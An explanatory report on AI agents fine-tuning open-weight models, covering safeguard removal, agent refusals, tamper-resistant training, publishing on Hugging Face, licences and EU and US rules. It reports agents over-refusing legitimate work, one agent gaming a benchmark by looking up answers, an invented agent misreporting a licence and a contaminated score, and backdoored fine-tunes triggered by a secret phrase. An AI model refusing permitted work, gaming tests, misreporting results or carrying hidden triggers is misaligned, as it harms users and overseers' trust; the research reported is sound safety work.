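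Some people have legitimate reasons to want these models. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models 30 tasks that involved finding software flaws in a closed test environment. A version of Gemma 4 31B with its safeguards removed succeeded in 14.0% of attempts, while Google's original succeeded in 0.7%. The 31B models refused nothing, so refusals didn't explain the gap. Removing safeguards can therefore make a model more useful for security work, which both attackers and defenders do.

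### Will agents refuse?

A company can prohibit harmful training in its usage policy, but a prohibited training run will be stopped only if the agent refuses or the company notices. The closest published tests of whether agents refuse are about biology, not removing safeguards.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent program, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Models allowed to reason showed some potential to identify more of the hazardous tasks.

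Agents also refuse harmless training work, which wastes honest users' time without preventing harm. In tests by Kampa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check and refused to edit them. The researchers had to add a note to every agent's instructions to explain that the files were its own.

A fine-tuning request can be harder to judge than a direct question because the danger may lie in the training data. The agent might see only a file of examples and an instruction to train on it. Qi and colleagues tried three automatic filters on openly harmful training examples, and each missed most of them. They also wrote examples that weakened safeguards without containing anything openly harmful, and every filter they tried passed those, as did GPT-4. Today's agents would probably do better than the 2023 filters, but Hugging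 Face's dataset check covers only format, so nothing in that step prompts an agent to examine the content.

If one agent refuses, the user can try another. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) wanted to test Claude Fable 5 on building AI tools for biology, but it refused. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, attempted the work. The user could also run an open-weight agent whose own safeguards are gone and that may not refuse at all.

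An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests as it is used. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B keep notes on strategies that had worked in earlier programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4% with them, although its weights had not changed. Agents that train models over many hours often keep similar notes.

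Refusals will stop some casual users and slow down others, but they can't prevent models without safeguards from spreading when people can already download them.

### What an agent adds beyond a download

A downloaded model with its safeguards removed contains only the information that the original did. An agent could go further by finding data on a dangerous subject and training the model on it, or by building a specialised tool that no chatbot can replace.

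Muthupandiyan and colleagues, who work at AISI and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested the second possibility on three legitimate tools. Agents had to build a model that did the same job as the published one. The researchers gave them the training data, 12 hours on one mid-priced GPU with no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of a research paper. The best known of the tools, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences to fit a given shape.

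When the agents had the full paper, Opus 5's versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 109.5% of the published model's score, and Kimi K3's averaged 92.0%. The original developers' code reached 89% under the same time limit. All four agents roughly matched a commercial molecule-design tool whose code is secret. None clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on it by looking up known structures instead of generating new ones.

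The average attempt cost between $12.73 and $31.24. Withholding details didn't help much, since Opus 5 matched ProteinMPNN even when given only the abstract. However, it may have memorized some of the original during training, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this. A score above 100% means the agent did well on one measurement, but it may not have built a better tool.

This experiment is the best evidence that agents can supply scarce expertise in building specialised models, though the models they built were not language models and the experiment didn't involve anything dangerous. Agents that can do this for harmless biology could in principle do it for harmful biology, and at least one open-weight agent was nearly as good as the closed ones.

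The training data was a large part of what the researchers provided. Someone with harmful aims would have to find and prepare it, which is one reason Muthupandiyan and colleagues support more work on controlling access to sensitive biological data. Getting from a model to a weapon would also take much more work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews controlled studies and finds limited evidence that general-purpose models substantially increase people's ability to create biological threats beyond what the internet already allows. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

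Ordinary misuse rarely seems to need new training. In one of 10a Labs' case studies, a developer had built hacking and malware programs on an existing model with its safeguards removed. The malicious part came from the prompts and the surrounding software. A coding agent could help write those too, but that is a general risk of coding agents and has little to do with fine-tuning.

Agents probably add little to the risk from removed safeguards, but they may add more risk by helping capable people build specialised models. This second risk is less certain but potentially much more serious, and it depends on whether the agent can get the training data.

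### Defences built into the weights

A user who wants a model without safeguards will skip any protection that depends on their cooperation. A defence against deliberate removal therefore has to be built into the weights before the developer releases them.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Some methods simulate an attacker during training and adjust the model so that the attack works less well. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with these defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It searched for effective attack settings for each model, as a determined attacker would, and most of the defences it tested failed.

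Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data and then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder filter ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

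The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests but much worse on questions about the filtered subject. They stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier defences.

This makes an attack more expensive, but an individual could still afford it. At Tinker's listed price for Qwen3-8B, training on 300 million tokens would cost about $132. Collecting that much relevant text is probably harder than paying for the training, though an agent with internet access might help.

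O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second defence made this harder, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Coding agents can search the web, so this weakness matters more for a model running inside an agent than for one that relies only on what it learned in training.

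Other researchers have since looked for better methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *DETER* (2026), this kept more useful knowledge and worked better in larger models. The token-filtering paper also says that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering. *DETER* uses the dangerous text in training instead. At intervals during pretraining, it updates the model to suppress what it would learn from that text, to try to make the subject harder to teach later.

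*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions the *Deep Ignorance* result by showing that slow relearning does not prove a model lacks the dangerous knowledge. People can rewrite a model's weights without changing any of its answers. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the one it multiplies leaves the product the same. But the rewritten model can learn faster or slower during fine-tuning. After a rewrite of this general kind, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model relearned the dangerous material more slowly than the filtered one. Filtering may still be what made the original models resistant.

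Filtering training data is the most promising defence for open weights, but it works only for specific knowledge that a developer can identify in advance. It can't stop a model from writing fraudulent emails, because that takes the same skills as writing honest ones. It also can't protect models people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical protections for open-weight models immature, and in August 2026 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved.

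### Safety tests during training

Honest users can protect the safeguards while they train, for example by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to one of the harmless collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates were well above the original model's 5.5%. Newer methods restrict how much training changes the parts of the model involved in refusing. *RefusalGuard* reports that its method preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA and still gave competitive results on school maths.

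Whatever the method, the user needs to test the result. The simplest test is to give the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare how often it refuses. If a model gives harmful answers to 16% of requests, as Llama did after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, a test of only 20 random requests will reveal at least one failure 97% of the time. A test that small won't reliably detect a rise from 1% to 3%.

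An agent can run this test on every checkpoint for very little money, but the user will probably have to ask for it. The user should also tell the agent to report the result next to the task score, and to stop if refusals fall by more than an agreed amount.

A second agent can look for problems that a fixed list of requests misses. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave an auditing agent tools to question a fine-tuned model and compare it with the original. In one case, the auditor disguised a harmful request and got a harmful answer from a model fine-tuned only on harmless instructions. A strong auditor may get harmful answers from almost any model, so comparing the model with the original is more informative than a single failure.

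Refusal tests work best for detecting accidental damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave normally unless a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% with it. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune can't rule out such hidden behaviour with a refusal test. Starting from the developer's official release avoids the problem unless the user's own training data introduces the behaviour.

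## Publishing a model that an agent trained

By the time an agent reports that a training run has finished, the model is usually on the Hub. The upload saves the model so the owner can load it later, and if the repository is public, anyone can download it. To release the model responsibly, somebody also has to test it, check that the licences of the base model and the data allow publication, and describe what the model is for and where it fails. An automatic upload can share the model before anyone has done this.

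### What the agent uploads

The rented machine's files disappear when the job ends, so Hugging Face tells the agent in its training skill to turn on uploading, which is off by default in the training software. Besides model repositories, Hugging Face offers storage buckets for checkpoints and logs. Someone who trains on their own GPU doesn't have to upload the model.

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the upload contains the model, its configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a draft of the model card, which is the description visitors see on the model's page.

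Publishing a fully fine-tuned model means uploading all its weights. The skill's sample script uses LoRA, so it uploads only an adapter, the small matrices that LoRA adds to the model. For a 7B model at rank 16, the adapter would take about 110 MB at 16 bits per number, compared with 14 GB for the full model. The adapter works only with the base model, so if the developer takes the base model down, people who haven't kept a copy of it can't use the adapter. The agent can avoid this by merging the adapter into the base model's weights before uploading, as it does when it makes a GGUF copy. The GGUF copy normally goes into its own repository.

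Once uploading is on, the software by default saves and uploads the model every 500 updates. If the bicycle shop's 2,000 emails go through the model three times, with eight emails per update, the run takes 750 updates. The first version would reach the Hub two-thirds of the way through, before anyone could have tested the finished model. A private repository is a better solution than uploading only at the end, because a crash before that single upload would lose the whole run.

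### Public or private?

Models published by following Hugging Face's December 2025 tutorial are public unless someone changes a setting. Several readers asked about this, but the comments below the tutorial contain no answer. According to the September 2025 documentation, new repositories are public by default, except in organisations that have set their default to private. The skill's sample script doesn't change this, and neither does the version in *hugging-face-model-trainer*, a copy of the skill from June 2026.

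Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains that people who upload a model through the Hub's web form have to choose between public and private. An agent that follows the sample script skips that choice. The public default also surprised people before agents did this work. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Save model to private by default via push_to_hub()*, a user noticed that a model uploaded from a notebook had become public and asked how to prevent it.

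The solution in that thread still applies. The user can tell the agent to set `hub_private_repo=True` in the training script. The software ignores this setting if the repository already exists, so an agent that reuses a public repository will still publish the new model. Creating an empty private repository before the run is therefore safer. The user can check the result by opening the model's address without logging in. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, outsiders who open a private repository get a "404" error, and they can't find it in search or copy it.

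Each repository has its own visibility setting, so a private model can have a public GGUF copy. The owner will probably put the emails on the Hub as a dataset so that the training job can read them, and that dataset needs to be made private separately. Private repositories still depend on Hugging Face's own security, and the July 2026 intruder reached five customer datasets.

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* gives more careful advice on publishing than the company's training skill. It recommends checking the documentation and code examples, then making the model public when it is ready. The skill would be more consistent with this advice if it created private repositories. A user can make a private model public by changing one setting, but can't recall copies that other people have made of a public model.

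### What an outsider can learn from the page

A complete model card lets readers trace a model's origins. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes fields for the base model, training datasets, licence and test results. The Hub turns the base model and dataset fields into links, and it can usually detect whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. The text below these fields should cover the intended uses, limitations and training settings.

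An agent can fill in much of this more reliably than a tired person, because it has the script and the logs. The training software automatically adds the settings and results to the draft card. But Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for a developer, a project organiser and someone who understands the model's effects on society, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, though one person can fill several of these roles. An agent that has only run the training doesn't know who will use the shop's model or what harm a wrong answer about brakes could cause, so any limitations it writes without asking the owner will be guesses.

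There is no standard field for whether an agent did the work. The owner can mention it in the text or add a custom tag, but a missing tag doesn't mean that a person trained the model. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a fuller record. Since April 2026, users have been able to upload session logs from Claude Code, Codex and Pi, another coding agent, and visitors can read each message and command in a viewer. A log could show where the data came from and how often the agent looked at the test. It could also expose passwords or customers' emails, so AI Engineer's *Self-Training Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Merve Noyan of Hugging Face, recommends removing private material first.

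In Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a "verified" badge on a test score means that the test ran on Hugging Face Jobs with a particular evaluation program and produced a valid cryptographic token. A "community" badge marks a score that someone has proposed and the model's owner hasn't yet accepted. Verification makes it hard to invent a score, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that memorised the questions will get the same high score on Hugging Face's machines. A score without a badge may be genuine, but the reader has to trust the owner or agent who reported it.

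### Missing documentation and changing licences

Many model cards are far from complete. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on the Hub, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information about bias and 32% specified a licence. These figures weight all models equally, including abandoned experiments, so documentation is probably better among the models people use. Agents could quickly raise all three percentages because they can easily fill in the fields, but a complete card can still be wrong.

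Licences often change as people build on each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found 162 different licences. When a derived model's licence differed from its parent's, the change was usually from commercial or restrictive terms to permissive ones, or to copyleft, which requires derived works to keep the same terms. A single ordering of the licences accounted for 84% of the changes. Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, was most often replaced with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

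Carelessness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because random mistakes would go in both directions. Some uploaders may have had permission, and some licences allow new terms for derived works. In other cases the uploader probably picked a familiar licence. Listing "MIT" on a model card doesn't cancel the conditions on the original weights, so later users may break terms they have never seen.

The problem continues when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025) audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. They also built a prototype that compares almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. A coding agent could run a similar check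 before each upload, which would be more useful than writing a longer model card.

More models may need licence checks. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with few conditions are losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies. An uploader can easily omit such a policy when filling in a new model card for a derived model.

A model's ancestry is harder to trace than the links on its page suggest, because no single field holds the whole record. The July 2025 data behind *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) contain about 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine tags with information from model cards to recover links that either source might lack.

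Delegated training can make these chains longer. If the bicycle shop runs SFT, then DPO, then a GGUF conversion, and uploads each result, a visitor to the GGUF page may have to follow three links to reach the original model and its licence. If the owner has kept the SFT version private, the chain ends in a 404 error. The agent can avoid both problems by naming the original model and its licence in the text of every card. Long chains affect many users, since 7% of downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* went to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

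### An invented example

Suppose a cycling club asks an agent for a model that answers repair questions. The agent starts from Acorn-4B, an invented base model whose licence bans safety-critical uses and requires derived models to keep that ban. It fine-tunes the model on WrenchTalk, an invented collection of mechanics' answers licensed only for non-commercial research, then uploads the result to a new public repository.

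The agent also writes the model card. It correctly names the base model and the dataset, but it gives the licence as Apache 2.0, perhaps because Hugging Face's sample card does. It adds that the model scored 68% on a 200-question repair test, compared with 63% for Acorn's official instruct model.

The new model got 136 questions right, but 40 of the test questions were also in WrenchTalk. If it memorised all 40, it got 96 of the other 160 right, or 60%. It is therefore probably three points worse than the official model, assuming that the official model hadn't seen the 40 leaked questions either and that those questions were no easier than the rest.

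A company that filters the Hub for Apache 2.0 models could now use this one in a paid app that advises people on their brakes. The company would be ignoring Acorn's ban. It might also be breaking WrenchTalk's terms, although whether a dataset's conditions bind a model trained on it depends on the wording and the law. A "verified" badge would make the 68% look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

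The card lists its sources, so a careful reader could find all of these errors by opening the two linked pages and searching the dataset for the test questions. If the agent had left those fields empty, the reader would have had almost nothing to check.

The club can make the repository private, restore Acorn's licence terms and report the score on the 160 clean questions. It then needs to get permission from WrenchTalk's owner or retrain the model on different data. The corrections won't reach anyone who has already downloaded the model, and they won't change a GGUF copy that a stranger has uploaded with the old model card.

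### The case for and against easy publication

Publishing a model lets other people use it without paying to train it again. The small prompt-rewriting model that ml-intern built, for example, could save many users from running the much larger original. If the owner also publishes the training script and the exact version of the data, other people can repeat the run and see whether it works. Anyone can also test a public model, propose corrected scores and point out a wrong licence.

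Clutter is the most obvious drawback. Hugging Face's documentation put the number of models at over two million in July 2026. Noyan estimated close to three million in that year's talk, which fits The AI Wire's August count. Most of these models have very few downloads.

Clutter on the Hub matters more to an agent that searches it and has to choose among dozens of near-identical fine-tunes than to someone who already knows which model to use. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* asks people to make large uploads as useful to others as possible, and gives "hundreds of automated quants" (quantized copies) as an example of uploads that use up an account's storage. A free account includes 100 GB of private storage, enough for about seven full 7B models at 16 bits or roughly 900 LoRA adapters of 110 MB, so few people need to make an adapter public just to save money.

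False claims are a bigger problem than clutter, because an agent can write a confident model card for a bad model in seconds. Readers have often treated a detailed card as a sign of care, but it is now much weaker evidence of that.

Publication is also hard to reverse. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Users organised an effort to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A bicycle shop's email model is unlikely to prompt a similar effort, but if it has memorised a customer's address, a single copy is enough to do harm. Editing a public model card may also fail to remove a leaked address, because repositories keep earlier versions.

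Almost all the benefit of publishing models comes from those that someone has tested and described. Delaying publication by a day to test and describe a model does very little harm, so an agent should upload the model privately and let a person decide whether to publish it.

### What Hugging Face scans for, forbids and removes

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the company scans every file each time someone changes a repository. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Hugging Face also lists scans for exposed passwords and keys and for pickle files (an older format that can run code when loaded), as well as scans by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. None of these scans is designed to detect a contaminated score, a wrong licence or a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

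Hugging Face's content rules focus on harm to people. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* centers on consent, including consent to how content on the platform represents someone. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the policy bans sexual depictions of minors, including AI-generated ones, and the exposure of private personal information. A model trained on customers' emails could break the privacy rule by accident. Hugging Face doesn't seem to ban models merely for lacking safeguards, since 10a Labs found thousands of such models on the Hub.

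Enforcement partly depends on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion on its page. This lets other users see the complaint, but it may discourage someone whose private information is in the model from reporting it.

Reports don't always lead to removal. When the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, the company removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nude images without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The group's full report, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and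 Semenzin, 2026), relied partly on a language model as a judge and left out private and restricted apps. All of this evidence concerns images, where violations are usually easy to see. Harmful language models are harder to find because a moderator has to run them and ask the right questions.

ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* describes the more formal process for copyright complaints. The owner of WrenchTalk could email Hugging Face and ask it to remove the cycling club's model. If it did, the club could file a counter-notice, and Hugging Face could restore the model unless the owner began legal action within 14 US business days. The stranger's GGUF copy is in a different repository, so the owner would have to find it and include it in the complaint.

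## Who is responsible, and where rules can apply

A takedown can remove one copy of a harmful model, but it doesn't determine who should have caught the problem earlier. In delegated training, several parties share the work, and most of them see only part of it.

### Five parties to one run

Suppose the bicycle shop uses Claude Code to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Hugging Face Jobs, then publishes the result on the Hub.

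| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Main duties now |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the shop) | The data, plan and results, if the owner looks | The run, the publication and any use of the model | Obey licences and service terms, and take reasonable care not to harm others |
| Agent's developer (Anthropic) | The conversation and the files the agent reads | Requests the agent refuses, and the user's account | Mostly concern its own models, not a customer's training data |
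| Base model's developer (Alibaba) | Almost nothing after the download | New downloads from its own page | Document its own model and warn of known limits |
| GPU provider (Hugging Face) | The account, the payment and often the script and logs | The job | Mostly general law and its own terms |
| Model host (Hugging Face) | The uploaded files and the model card | Access to its own copy | Handle legal complaints and enforce its content rules |

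Hugging Face has two of these roles here, and a third when the customer uses ml-intern, so it could compare the dataset, the script and the finished model. If the owner trains on their own GPU and never uploads the model, there is no outside GPU provider or host to check anything.

The agent isn't on the list because it can't hold legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a model has to be a person, a company, a public authority or a similar body. The European Commission (2025) gave examples in its July guidelines. An organisation that releases a model it had another organisation develop is the provider, and so is someone who uploads their own model to another company's site. Both examples suggest that the shop would be the provider, if fine-tuning makes anyone a provider at all.

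### When the user approved only the cost

Suppose the owner adds a public dataset of repair advice to the shop's emails. The agent checks the format, proposes a $3 job and starts it once the owner agrees. Nobody reads the advice, and some of it is wrong about brakes. The shop puts the model on its website, a customer follows the model's instructions, and the customer's brakes fail.

The owner agreed to spend $3 and never vouched for the data, but did choose to let customers use the model. A few test questions about brakes might have prevented the accident. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who customises a model has to take reasonable precautions under national tort law, whatever their status under the AI Act. Approving a price is poor evidence of taking those precautions. Discrimination law is stricter, because a business can be liable for contributing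 to discrimination even if it wasn't careless.

To find the source of a fault, Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping the original model and giving both versions the same questions. If Qwen3-4B gives correct advice about brakes and the shop's version doesn't, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. In their view, the original developer generally isn't liable for risks that come only from how someone else applies the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

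Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to assess. Its agent opened the dataset before training, but only to check the format. Anthropic can't verify brake advice for every customer, but it can decide what the agent displays when it asks for approval. Ten random training examples, the licences and the planned tests would fit on one screen. Many users would approve the job without reading them, but they would have had a chance to notice a problem.

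The owner therefore bears most of the responsibility for the accident, and the agent's developer bears some for an approval step that covers only spending. The dataset's publisher, who isn't among the five parties, may also be at fault if it advertised the advice as checked.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently do many different tasks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who has to comply after someone fine-tunes such a model.

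Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

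The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. It set the limit high so that most fine-tuning and minor changes wouldn't trigger a provider's duties. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model has three modest duties: to document the change, adopt a policy for following EU copyright law and publish a summary of the new training content. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation duty but leaves the other two. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

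The one-third figure appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without a new law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes the changes, including delays to several duties and a new prohibition, but mentions no change to the one-third rule. The Commission's AI Office also published answers to common questions in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that these answers link a fine-tuner's duties to the level of modification and to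 control over the resulting system, but it mentions no new threshold.

### The calculation for a small model

A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradients.

Fine-tuning a 4B model on 50 million tokens takes about

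6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for a 4B model comes to

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) = 8.64 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.88 × 10²³, so the fine-tuning run would need 240,000 times as much compute to reach that threshold. LoRA takes fewer operations than full fine-tuning, so it falls even further short.

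The number of parameters cancels out, so the user only has to compare token counts. A third of 36 trillion is 12 trillion, and training on that many tokens would cost about $5.3 million at Tinker's listed price for Qwen3-8B.

Even the largest agent project so far probably used far less compute than the threshold. Zhou and colleagues' four agents used 3,086 GPU-hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a model that matched Alibaba's instruct version. If every GPU had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, about the top speed of an H100, the total would have been 1.1 × 10²² operations, or about 1/26 of the threshold. A user can therefore have an agent change a model a great deal without becoming a provider. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

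### Small changes that do harm

Computation is a poor measure of harm. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20.

Hacker and Holweg describe a hypothetical model that generates a false criminal accusation against a law professor because its fine-tuning data happened to include news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. Training that might take only a few minutes could do the professor lasting damage.

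They would keep the one-third rule and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier would work out how the changed model might fail and how serious the results would be. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider. Training on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but training on hate speech or changing the weights to stop a model refusing would not.

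This would cover many more harmful changes but be much harder to apply. The shop owner can count tokens but can't easily predict whether wrong answers about brakes will make the model deceptive on other subjects. Two honest people could scan the same model and disagree. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose won't report the result, so a regulator would have to find the model first. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance for small firms, which would still be liable for harm.

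The current guidelines leave a little room for a broader reading. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) notes that the threshold is only indicative, so a modification below it could still count if it changed the model enough. That argument is difficult to make about a 4B model whose refusals are gone, because the model can do much the same things as before and systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models. The Commission's FAQ is also firmer than its guidelines, stating that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed the one-third threshold. Someone who strips the safeguards from a small model therefore probably takes on no duties as its provider.

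Distillation could be an exception. Hacker and Holweg argue that it generally produces a new model, so whoever does it would have all the duties of a provider, however little computation it took. Agents often train on a stronger model's answers, so this reading could affect many more users than the one-third rule does. A model that does only one narrow task, such as the prompt rewriter that ml-intern built, would probably still be exempt because it isn't general-purpose.

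### Duties that depend on use

A business that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells a product under its own brand is the provider of an AI system but not of the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The duties for systems depend on what the system does, so they can apply however small the training run was.

If the shop puts a new chatbot on its website, it has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown reports that this rule took effect in August 2026 for new systems. Since 2 December, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have also had to, with some exceptions, mark the output so that software can detect it.

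The same 4B model would probably be part of a high-risk system if the shop sold it as a tool for ranking job applicants. Much stricter rules for such uses apply from December 2027. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. An agent that writes "suitable for any task" in a product's documentation could therefore add to the owner's legal duties.

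From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safety measures. It applies to a person who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose, however little computation the fine-tuning takes.

Liability for accidents follows different rules. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, and member states have until this month to put it into national law. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so it could apply to the brake accident.

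Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same thing in this directive as in the AI Act. Under their own risk test, that would make many careless fine-tuners liable as manufacturers. If the Commission's one-third rule were used instead, almost none of them would be covered, and injured customers would have to rely on national tort law. Courts therefore have good reason not to borrow the one-third rule when they decide who pays for an injury.

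### State laws for much larger models

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models, all with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Fine-tuning someone else's model probably doesn't make a person a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because that person must have used, or intend to use, at least the law's threshold amount of computation. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticised the bill for requiring a transparency report on "substantially modified" models without making clear who must have modified them. The enacted law largely resolves this, since only frontier developers have to publish the reports. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers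 with annual revenue above $500 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law's thresholds as materially identical to those of the other two. The main difference is that large developers must also undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

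Lawmakers have considered broader rules for derived models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the state removed that clause in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

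The table compares these thresholds with the 50-million-token run.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Times larger than the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the original computation is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 28,000 |
| EU, for Qwen3-4B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 240,000 |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning clause (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 25 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 83 million |

More developers will come under the state laws as models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. People who fine-tune a small model on a rented GPU will still be far below that threshold.

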